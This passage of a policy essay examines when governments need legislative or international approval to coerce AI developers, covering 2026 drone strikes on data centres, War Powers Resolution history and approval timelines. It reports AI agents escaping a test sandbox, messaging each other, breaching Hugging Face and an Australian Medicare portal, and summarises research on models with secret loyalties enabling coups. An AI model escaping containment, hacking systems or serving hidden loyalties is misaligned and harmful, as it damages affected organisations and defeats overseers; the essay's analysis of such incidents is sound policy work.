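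Until recently, a military strike on a data centre was hypothetical. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged, possibly by a drone that landed nearby.

The attacks interrupted banking and payments, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) explains that the attacks impaired two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE network. Cloud companies spread their equipment across zones so that one failure does not stop the whole service.

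SMEX, a digital-rights group, reports that further Iranian attacks damaged Amazon's sites in Bahrain in March and April. It also cites civil-society reports that American and Israeli forces hit at least two data centres in Tehran, one reportedly linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. On 31 March Iranian state media threatened American companies including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*.

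The Revolutionary Guards claimed that the Amazon data centres supported American military and intelligence networks. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, thought the data centres were very likely purely civilian and that targeting them was therefore unlawful, according to Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (2026).

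Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* is more cautious. Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker may target a data centre only if it is a military objective, meaning that its use or intended future use makes an effective contribution to military action and that damaging it offers a definite military advantage. If in doubt, the attacker must treat it as civilian. The US military uses Amazon's cloud services, but it normally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on military premises. There was no public evidence that it had used the sites attacked.

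Iranian state television reported that the attacks were meant to "identify" the centres' role in supporting the enemy. That would be no defence, since an attacker has to establish a target's military role before striking it. But nobody outside the governments and companies involved can say for certain whether the centres had a military role.

These rules create a problem for people who want governments to bomb a rogue training cluster. A data centre where a company trains a commercial model is normally a civilian building, however dangerous the model might become. Just Security adds that a data centre is not a military objective merely because an army now operates a model that was trained there. The case for a strike would be stronger if an army ran its systems there or planned to. A vote in Congress could make a strike lawful under American law, but it would not make a civilian building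 a military objective.

### Where compute differs from a military target

A reactor or an airfield will still be there after a month of debate, but a developer may have copied a model's weights elsewhere by then. If a government's spies stole the weights, the theft would probably not count as a use of force or the start of hostilities, because nothing would be damaged. Theft would therefore trigger the fewest rules, even though it is one of the least reversible forms of coercion.

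A government can often undo a shutdown but not a death, which is a good reason to require prior approval for an air strike even if later confirmation is enough for a shutdown. The boat-strike reading leads to nearly the opposite result. Under it, strikes that killed 65 people fell outside the War Powers Resolution because the people firing were safe. Congress was understandably worried about American soldiers in 1973, but coercion of AI developers mostly endangers other people.

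The target may also be a company in the enforcing government's own territory, where officials can usually make a written demand instead of using military force. Even a data centre abroad may belong to a domestic company. If the US government had wanted to stop a training run at Amazon's sites in the Gulf, it could have pressured Amazon in Washington. The rules on force depend mainly on where a building is, even though control over compute often depends on who owns the chips.

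Finally, the same building may serve a hospital, a bank and an AI developer. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) cites an accidental fire at a Strasbourg data centre in 2021 that knocked out more than 3.6 million web pages. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that a data centre with both civilian and military users may become a legitimate target.

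Lawyers disagree about how much protection the civilian users then have. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective, so they do not count damage to the civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks an attacker must weigh that damage and try to reduce it, which could mean using a cyber operation instead of a missile. Under either approach, the attacker must consider foreseeable deaths outside the building, such as deaths at a hospital that loses a critical service, but not inconvenience to bank customers.

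An ordinary shutdown order raises the same concern in peacetime. If officials cut the power to a shared data centre because they cannot isolate one customer's chips, patients and depositors whose hospitals and banks use it will suffer because of another customer's model. The body approving the order would need to know who else uses the data centre, but cloud companies rarely publish that information.

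### Which parts of the analogy survive

The rules on force apply directly to a missile strike or a commando raid abroad, so no analogy is needed. A government should need the same approval to bomb a data centre as to bomb a factory. The civilian uses of most data centres are a reason to apply those rules strictly, and the novelty of AI does not justify relaxing them.

The "scale and effects" test works fairly well for sabotage that breaks equipment or endangers people. It is much less useful for corrupted models and stolen weights, which can cause enormous losses without physical damage. States could fill that gap by agreeing that deliberately ruining another country's training run requires the same justification as damaging its hardware.

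The American test for hostilities, as the executive now reads it, is a poor model for new legislation. Congress would do better to base any approval requirement on whether the measure could kill people, whether officials could reverse it, and how many bystanders would lose services they depend on. A narrow order to withdraw one product would then need only a clear statute, while an order that shut down a shared data centre could require a vote even if it put no soldier at risk.

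## Whether approval can come in time

A vote on an order to AI developers is useful only if it can happen before the harm. Legislatures and the UN Security Council have sometimes approved coercion within days and sometimes taken months. But in two of the best-documented AI incidents of 2026, most of the time passed before anyone in government knew they had a decision to make.

### How long approval has taken

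| Body | Trigger | Approval | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council, Korea | North Korea invades the South, 25 June 1950 | Council recommends military help for the South, 27 June | 2 |
| Security Council, Kuwait | Iraq invades, 2 August 1990 | Council authorises force, 29 November | 119 |
| Security Council, Libya | Protests begin, 15 February 2011 | Council authorises force, 17 March | 30 |
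| US Congress | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Both chambers authorise force, 14 September; president signs, 18 September | 3 to pass, 7 to sign |
| German Bundestag | Taliban enter Kabul, 15 August 2021 | Consent to a military evacuation, 25 August | 10 |
| British Parliament | Government announces a recall, 11 April 2025 | Law on steelmakers, 12 April | 1 |

The Security Council's vote on Korea was quick partly because the Soviet Union, which could have vetoed the resolution, was boycotting the Council. Even so, President Truman had ordered American aircraft and ships into action some hours before the vote.

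The Council can vote faster than the 119 days it took to authorise force over Kuwait. It imposed sanctions on Iraq within four days of the invasion, but the vote on force took longer because the United States and its allies needed months to move troops to the Gulf and diplomats were still trying to get Iraq to leave. Over Libya, the Council authorised force five days after the Arab League asked for a no-fly zone.

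The British case most closely resembles an order to an AI developer. In late March 2025, the Chinese owner of British Steel announced plans that could close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. Ministers feared that the furnaces would run out of raw materials and cool, which can make them very hard to restart. They recalled Parliament from its Easter break, and on a Saturday both Houses passed a law letting ministers direct steel companies to keep plants running. Opposition members wanted an expiry date, but the law has none.

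These examples make approval look easier than it is, because the table leaves out requests that failed. The facts in these cases were also mostly public. Members of Congress knew without expert help that the United States had been attacked, but members voting on an AI order might have to judge a disputed technical report.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents reached the internet on 8 July. They got confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and by 00:50 on Monday, about 44 hours later, they were downloading the company's private source code.

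Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, after an analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events. The company had told law enforcement but did not know which model the agents were using, so even an official with the power to shut down a model would not have known where to send the order.

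OpenAI did not know either when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal systems, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. The next day they found evidence connecting the agents to Hugging Face, which OpenAI made public on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages for each other and gaining unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, another alert led staff to the same kind of test, and they advised that it did not need to be stopped. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the people leading its response in early July did not realise how significant the agents' messages were.

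### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicines during internal training and evaluation when it gained access to non-public files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours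 later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay. He said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

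### Where the time went

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI identifies its agents' role | 20 July, 9 days later | By 12 August, up to 54 days later |
| OpenAI tells the affected organisation | 20 July, the same day | 10 September, 29 days later |
| Prime minister's office learns | Not applicable | About 19 September, 9 days later |
| Time spent waiting for a vote | None | None |

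The delays in both cases came from detection and reporting. In the Medicare case, 92 days passed between the break-in and the news reaching the prime minister's office. If Australia had then needed a vote that took three days, as one did in Congress in 2001, the delay would have grown by about 3%. In the Hugging Face case, a three-day vote would have added a third to the nine days OpenAI took to identify its agents, but the company had already begun stopping the tests.

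Even when officials hear of a danger quickly, waiting for approval can cause most of the delay. Keeping Pace News' *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* reports that Amazon told senior officials about the Fable 5 jailbreak on a Thursday evening in June, and that the Commerce Department sent its order to Anthropic the next day. Even a three-day vote would have quadrupled that interval. As companies get better at noticing and reporting incidents, a slow vote will account for a larger share of the delay.

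For now, governments would probably gain more time from faster reporting than from removing approval requirements. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Australia is considering a mandatory reporting scheme for AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI told the hearing it would welcome. But a reporting deadline helps only if the company recognises what it has found. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline might have helped little on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff had seen a warning but thought the test could continue.

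Early reports are also less reliable. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it now thinks it should have shared partial information sooner. In its email of 10 September, the company said it had no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that by the end of the month the company was listing credentials among what the agent had retrieved. Legislators who voted on the first report would have been misinformed on a fairly important point.

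### Slow and fast dangers

Whether approval can come in time depends on how long officials have between learning of a danger and the harm occurring. A danger is slow if they have weeks or months, and fast if they have only hours or a few days.

A data centre under construction is a slow danger, since it may take a year or more to build and cannot train anything until it has power and chips. A three-month training run is usually slow too. Approval took 30 days for Libya, which would fit within either period, and 119 days for Kuwait, which would still fit within the construction of a data centre. Prior specific approval is therefore realistic, including from an international body if the site is abroad and no state vetoes it. There would also be time to send inspectors first.

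Officials who discover a three-month training run two weeks before it ends have much less time to get approval than officials who knew about it from the start. A legislature could prepare by approving an order in advance that would take effect only if inspectors found that the developer had exceeded a stated compute limit.

A planned release of model weights also gives the approving body a deadline, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

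The agents that attacked Hugging Face went from confidential data to source code in less time than the Security Council took to act on Korea. Only the British vote was clearly quicker than the agents, and it required a government majority, a cooperative opposition and a bill ready to pass. Officials facing an agent loose on a network need standing delegated authority to act, with confirmation afterwards if the order is still in force.

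Confirmation may come too late to change much in a short emergency. German troops began flying people out of Kabul on 16 August 2021, the Bundestag consented on the 25th, and the last flight left the next day. Members could still judge the government's actions, but they could stop little of the operation. Confirmation is more useful for longer measures, such as the 18-day June order against Anthropic.

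Even an official with delegated power may be too slow. On 19 July OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours to stop the tests after an alert, even though they controlled the machines. A government department would first have to hear about the problem and then find the right company. For the fastest dangers, legislators might do better to require developers in advance to stop a run when they see specified warning signs, such as an agent gaining unauthorised internet access. Such a rule would have left OpenAI's staff less discretion to let the tests continue in June.

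Compulsion rarely presents this problem. The Pentagon's months of talks with Anthropic, for example, left Congress ample time to vote.

### The cost of waiting

A calculation can help a government decide whether to wait for approval. If *h* is the chance each day of a harm that the order would prevent, *L* is the size of that harm, and *T* is the number of days approval takes, the expected harm from waiting is *h × T × L*.

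Waiting gives reviewers a chance to stop a wrongful order. Let *p* be the chance that the order is wrongful and that review stops it, and *C* the harm a wrongful order would cause. The expected benefit of waiting is then *p × C*. Waiting is worthwhile if this benefit exceeds the expected harm from delay, so the longest worthwhile wait is *p × C* divided by *h × L*.

All the numbers in these two examples are invented:

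| | Halting a large training run | Shutting down a model whose agents are loose on a network |
|---|---|---|
| Daily chance of harm (*h*) | 0.01% | 10% |
| Size of harm (*L*) | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Days of waiting (*T*) | 30 | 3 |
| Cost of waiting (*h × T × L*) | $300 million | $600 million |
| Chance that review stops a wrongful order (*p*) | 20% | 20% |
| Cost of a wrongful order (*C*) | $5 billion | $500 million |
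| Benefit of waiting (*p × C*) | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Longest worthwhile wait | 100 days | Half a day |

On these numbers, officials should wait for approval before halting the training run but should shut down the loose agents at once.

The answer depends most on the daily chance of harm. If it is 0.1% for the training run instead of 0.01%, waiting 30 days costs $3 billion and officials should not wait that long. If it is 1% for the loose agents instead of 10%, waiting three days costs only $60 million and becomes worthwhile. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about either number.

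The other estimates, except the size of the harm, are generally easier to narrow down. Past votes give some idea of how long approval takes, and a company's accounts give some idea of what a shutdown would cost it. The chance that review stops a wrongful order cannot exceed 100%, and even at 100% the benefit of waiting in the loose-agent example would be $500 million, still less than the cost. The size of the harm affects the result as much as the daily chance does, so someone who thinks human extinction is possible can justify immediate action even if the daily chance is very small.

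The official who wants the order will often also estimate the danger, so an approving body should put most of its effort into checking that estimate. The estimate was also the main point in dispute between the government and Anthropic in June. Reviewers should also consider the harm an order would do to people outside the company, such as the cybersecurity researchers who objected to the June order.

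The calculation treats the daily chance as constant, although the danger may grow as a training run nears its end. Multiplying that chance by the number of days also slightly overstates the risk when the chance is high. A 10% daily chance over three days gives a total risk of about 27%, not 30%. The calculation also assumes that the order would work and that reviewers would never reject a justified one. If reviewers might reject a justified order, waiting for their approval is less attractive.

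Whether officials can undo the measure also matters a great deal. Suppose they could pause the training run for 30 days while legislators considered the case, and the developer could then resume from a saved copy. If a mistaken pause cost $200 million instead of $5 billion, waiting for approval would have an expected benefit of only $40 million and a cost of $300 million. Officials should then pause the run first and seek confirmation afterwards, even though the danger develops slowly. Destroying the data centre by mistake would cost much more, so the case for voting first would be stronger.

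## Whether approval requirements restrain governments

Even when there is time for a vote, an approval requirement restrains a government only if officials ask for approval, or stop when they do not get it. Governments have faced such requirements for wars and national emergencies for decades. They have usually followed the easy procedures, such as sending reports, but have often evaded the ones that would have stopped them from acting.

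### Fifty years of the War Powers Resolution

Presidents have mostly obeyed the Resolution's duty to report. *War Powers Resolution Reporting* (Bridgeman, 2020) analyses the 105 unclassified reports that presidents sent under the 48-hour rule up to the end of 2019. In 97 of them, the president relied on his constitutional powers alone. Thirty-eight of the 105 concerned actual or imminent hostilities, and in 34 of those the president cited no statute. Bridgeman classes the action in half of those 34 as arguably going beyond repelling attacks and protecting Americans, the purposes for which a president has the best claim to act without Congress.

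Presidents have been much warier of the sixty-day limit. *The War Powers Resolution* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) gives a wider count of 168 presidential reports to Congress up to March 2017. Only one cited the section that starts the sixty-day clock. That report concerned the 1975 rescue of the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship that Cambodian forces had seized, and the operation was already over when Congress received it.

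Congress has never used the War Powers Resolution to force a president to end a military operation. President Clinton bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without authorisation. In 2019 both chambers voted to end American support for the Saudi war in Yemen, but President Trump vetoed the measure. Defense One (2026) notes that federal judges have long avoided disputes about the Resolution, especially those brought by members of Congress.

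The best evidence in the Resolution's favour is that Congress authorised the major American wars that began between 1975 and 2019: the Gulf War, the campaign after the September 2001 attacks, and the invasion of Iraq. The sixty-day limit may have encouraged presidents to ask for authorisation, but Bridgeman cautions that her data cannot show this, since they may have had other reasons. Trump broke this pattern in February 2026 by starting a large war against Iran without authorisation.

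### The votes on Iran

Congress has voted on the use of force unusually often since late 2025. The main votes on ending or preventing operations were:

| Date | Chamber and subject | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Senate, boat strikes | 48–51 | Failed |
| 6 November 2025 | Senate, Venezuela | 49–51 | Failed |
| 3 June 2026 | House, Iran | 215–208 | Adopted |
| 23 June 2026 | Senate, same resolution | 50–48 | Adopted |
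| 23 July 2026 | House, second Iran resolution | 214–208 | Adopted |
| 23 July 2026 | Senate, separate binding measure on Iran | 47–49 | Failed |
| 24 September 2026 | Senate, the House's July resolution | 49–50 | Failed |
| 19 November 2026 | Senate, third House resolution on Iran | 48–51 | Failed |

The June resolution was the first of its kind to pass both chambers. Its sponsor, Representative Gregory Meeks, insisted that it was binding (States Newsroom, *US Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over war in Iran*, 2026). A White House official told ABC News that the resolution had "no significance" because hostilities had ended with the ceasefire of 7 April (*Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump*, 2026).

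That was hard to reconcile with the president's own reports. The War Powers Resolution Reporting Project's *War Powers Reporting by President, Purpose/Mission, and Domestic Legal Authority* reproduces a report in which Trump told Congress that American forces had begun striking Iran on 9 June, two weeks before the Senate voted. They struck again on 26 June, three days after the vote. By the time the House passed its second resolution, they had attacked on twelve consecutive nights.

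Trump reported these strikes in three separate letters between 12 June and 10 July, each about a new incident. Bridgeman describes an earlier example from 1987 and 1988, when President Reagan sent six reports about clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf and his administration treated each clash as starting its own sixty-day period. A president who does this can fight for many months without reaching the end of a sixty-day period.

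The sixty-day deadline did influence some legislators. Republican Senator Thom Tillis supported the September resolution because sixty days had passed since Trump reported renewed fighting in July, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*. In November he voted against a similar resolution, explaining that it would not go to the president and was "just a statement from Congress".

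Others thought it was too late to object once the war had started. CFR's *Congress Declines to Demand a Say in the Iran War* quotes Senator Todd Young, who backed a limit on operations in Venezuela in January but warned in March that restricting the president's military options would increase the danger from Iran. Any vote held after a measure has begun has this weakness, because members have to consider the risks of stopping it as well as whether the president should have started it.

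Political pressure has not restrained the president quickly either, although Posner and Vermeule expected it to work better than statutes. About six in ten voters said in an Associated Press poll that attacking Iran had been the wrong decision, and Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in November, yet the war continued. Senate Democrats are now considering limits on funding for the war, according to Murray in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*.

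### *Chadha* and the lost veto

The June resolution had little legal force because of *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a Supreme Court case about a deportation. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and an immigration judge allowed him to remain in the United States. The law let either chamber of Congress overrule such decisions, and the House did so in 1975. The Court held that a vote that changes someone's legal rights is legislation, so both chambers must pass the measure and send it to the president to sign or veto.

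A concurrent resolution passes both chambers but never goes to the president, so most lawyers think *Chadha* makes it unenforceable too. Congress can still pass a joint resolution, but the president can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. A president with 34 reliable senators can keep a measure going against the wishes of everyone else in Congress. Just Security calls this an inversion of the Constitution, which requires a majority to agree before a war starts.

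*Chadha* had the same effect on the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Congress passed the act to control the special powers presidents gain by declaring an emergency, and originally kept the right to end an emergency by concurrent resolution.

Presidents had declared 91 emergencies under the act by 24 June 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. Trump declared eleven between January 2025 and January 2026, as many as President Biden had in four years. POGO's *Fact Sheet Reforming the National Emergencies Act* counts more than 40 still in force and finds that Congress has effectively ended only one, the covid emergency, through a resolution that Biden signed in 2023. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end the emergency Trump was using to fund a border wall, but he vetoed both attempts.

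Emergencies under the act expire after a year, but the expiry date has little effect because a president who wants to keep the powers can renew the emergency alone by publishing a notice. Trump renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran again in November 2025. Another Iran emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late.

People affected by an emergency declaration can't count on the courts to review it either, because judges often treat the decision to declare an emergency as a political question, as Diamond (2026) explains in *One Emergency After Another*. A declaration can also give the government powers that have no other conditions. Trump used his energy emergency to waive limits in the Defense Production Act on directing investment in domestic industry. A president who declared an emergency over AI could do the same.

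### Parliaments with a veto

Legislatures elsewhere have sometimes stopped their governments. On 1 March 2003 Turkey's parliament voted on whether to let tens of thousands of American troops invade Iraq from Turkey. More members voted for the proposal than against it, but abstentions left it short of the required majority, and the troops did not enter Iraq by that route.

On 29 August 2013 Prime Minister David Cameron asked the House of Commons to support military action against Syria in principle, after a chemical attack near Damascus. He lost by 285 votes to 272. Only a recent convention called for the vote, so the result did not legally bind him, but he said at once that the government would act accordingly. Two days later President Obama announced that he would ask Congress to authorise strikes. Neither chamber had voted when Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to remove Syria's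 chemical weapons.

The British convention proved weaker the next time a government wanted to strike Syria over chemical weapons. In April 2018 Prime Minister Theresa May joined American and French air strikes while Parliament was on holiday, and MPs debated the strikes afterwards.

Individual cases cannot show whether a veto usually makes a difference, so political scientists have compared countries. Sandra Dieterich, Hartwig Hummel and Stefan Marschall surveyed the war powers of 25 European parliaments as they stood in early 2003. In *Bringing Democracy Back In* (2015), they compared parliaments' war powers with how involved governments were in the Iraq war. Countries whose parliaments had stronger war powers tended to be less involved. The Iraq war is a useful test because most Europeans opposed it, so a parliament that reflected public opinion had a reason to object.

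Wolfgang Wagner's *Is There a Parliamentary Peace?* (2018) covers a longer period, comparing democracies' participation in interventions from Kosovo in 1999 to the campaign against Islamic State. Wagner did not find that a parliamentary veto consistently kept countries out. Even in the Iraq war, some countries with a veto took part. Denmark's government needed parliament's consent, got it by 61 votes to 50, and sent a submarine and a warship.

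Both findings could be right. A veto may matter when the public opposes a war, and make little difference when the government, its majority and the voters agree. The comparison over Iraq is also hard to interpret, because a country already wary of war may give its parliament more power for that reason. Germany is an obvious example, and its government might have stayed out of Iraq whatever the approval rules.

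### Requests that governments never make

Counting votes can make an approval requirement look weaker than it is. A government that expects to lose may drop its plan before anyone outside government hears of it, so that only the requests it expected to win reach a vote. The Bundestag has never refused a German government's request to deploy troops, but that record does not show that its consent is a formality.

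Suppose a government considers 100 operations and would lose the vote on 30 of them. If it predicts 28 of those defeats and drops the plans, it asks for approval 72 times and wins 70. Observers see a legislature that approves 97% of requests, although the requirement stopped 30 operations. (These numbers are invented.)

There are occasional public signs that the prospect of a legislative vote restrains governments. In November 2018 the United States stopped refuelling Saudi aircraft over Yemen, a few weeks before the Senate passed a resolution to end American involvement. The Trump administration may have wanted to weaken support for the resolution, though it had other reasons to distance itself from the war.

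Wagner compares how often countries fight, which avoids part of this problem because operations that a government never proposed also lower the country's total. His weak result is therefore more informative than a count of votes would be.

A government may also make no request because it has found a way around the approval requirement. After lawyers decided that the boat strikes were not hostilities, Trump did not need to ask Congress to continue them. An absence of refused requests could therefore mean that a government restrained itself or that it redefined what it was doing. To tell which, researchers need to know what officials considered and rejected, and governments rarely publish that information.

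This will be a problem for judging AI legislation too. If Congress required a vote before officials could compel a developer to supply a model, a long period without votes might mean that officials had stopped making such demands or that they had started making them informally. For example, they could threaten a company with a supply-chain designation to get it to sign a "voluntary" agreement.

### Force without the Security Council

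Governments have used force several times after concluding that the Security Council would not approve it. In 1999 NATO members did not ask the Council to authorise their air campaign over Kosovo, because they expected Russia and China to veto it. Two days after the bombing began, Russia proposed a resolution demanding that it stop, and only three of the Council's fifteen members voted in favour.

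In early 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain did seek a further resolution on Iraq. They abandoned the attempt on 17 March, when they lacked the nine votes they needed and France had promised a veto. The invasion began three days later. In both cases the Council did not punish the states responsible, and it soon passed resolutions dealing with the situation those states had created.

The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's approval, but the lack of approval influenced how many other countries would help. Canada refused to join without a new resolution. Allied governments had reimbursed the United States for most of its costs in the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had authorised, but American taxpayers paid for most of the 2003 war.

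For AI, the value of international approval would depend on how much help the enforcing state needed from others. A chip embargo depends on the few countries that make advanced chips, and they could insist on an independent finding of breach before taking part. A state that planned to sabotage a data centre by itself would have much less reason to seek their approval.

International approval can also weaken a domestic requirement. Of the 17 operations that Bridgeman thinks stretched the president's authority, seven had Security Council authorisation and six had the consent of the country concerned. Presidents seem more willing to bypass Congress when they have support abroad. A treaty that let an international body approve action against a data centre should therefore make explicit that each government still needs any approval its own laws require.

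### How AI raises the stakes

This record mostly covers governments that remained answerable to voters. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power and keep it.

Like O'Keefe, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that AI systems might not refuse orders the way soldiers and officials can. If such systems could fight, plan and administer as well as people, a leader could take over a government without anyone else's help. They identify three dangers: leaders could openly deploy AI systems that obey only them, someone could secretly build such loyalty into systems that others trust, or a few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

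The case for requiring outside approval is stronger when a government compels an AI developer. An executive that orders a developer to remove a model's ability to refuse instructions may remove the check that soldiers and civil servants now provide by being able to refuse orders. If it also demands exclusive use of the model, it gains an advantage over every other institution. Anyone weighing whether to wait for approval would have to count, among the harms of a wrongful order, a small chance of losing democratic government in a way that a later vote could not reverse.

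Today's models cannot replace an army, so the risk of a coup is a weak objection to an ordinary purchase of AI software. While a takeover still depends on human help, a clear requirement for legislative approval would let officers, officials and company employees know when an order was unlawful, even though a leader attempting a coup would ignore the requirement. The requirement would be most useful if Congress adopted it before AI systems could do those people's jobs.

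Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry that the head of a leading AI developer could secretly train models to serve him, and then sell them to the government and the armed forces. Voters cannot remove a chief executive, and a rule that stopped officials from acting until Congress agreed could leave him in control of the most capable systems, much as it could leave a dangerous model running.

Companies can also do harm without planning to, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face break-in. If nobody outside a company can order it to stop, the only safeguard is the company's own judgement.

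The danger from developers is a good reason to let officials restrain a company quickly, but not to let them take over its models. If officials suspect that a model has a secret loyalty, they can order the company to suspend it and let independent experts examine it, without obtaining a copy that only the president's staff can use. But a president could also concentrate power by suspending every leading developer except an ally, which would give that ally the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. This is a reason to require confirmation for lasting shutdown orders.

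### Rules that are harder to evade

Automatic expiry has a clear advantage over a power to terminate. If the Iran war had needed a new majority in both chambers to continue, the Senate's 50–48 vote in June might have ended it. Because Congress instead had to make the president stop, the vote did not end the war. Some senators might have voted differently if the result had been binding, but the president would have had to persuade them.

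An expiry date restrains a government only if someone other than the official who issued the order decides whether to extend it. The issuing official decides on the annual renewals under the National Emergencies Act, and would decide on the 90-day renewals under the FRONTIER Act. The proposed National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025 would shorten the initial life of an emergency declaration to 20 days on which Congress is in session.

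The War Powers Resolution also has an automatic deadline, and presidents have avoided it by arguing about when the clock starts and stops. An AI statute could prevent much of that argument by counting from the date on the order. It should bar officials from issuing a new order on the same facts when the old one lapses. Otherwise a secretary could restart the clock with each new order, copying the practice of treating each clash with Iran as a new conflict.

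An AI developer is better placed to enforce a deadline than members of Congress have been. Judges often hold that legislators who object to a war have not suffered the kind of injury that lets them sue, but a company that has lost its main product clearly has. Once a shutdown order lapses, the company can put the model back on sale, and officials who want to stop it must find another legal basis. A confirmation requirement would therefore restrain governments more effectively when they act against developers than it has when they go to war.

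A government should need approval before it compels a developer to hand over a model, because officials could keep the model even if they lost a later vote. The rule would still have to define compulsion to include threats and informal pressure, and penalise officials who evade it. Otherwise the government could obtain the model the way it obtained Anthropic's promises in June, by negotiating while an order was in force.
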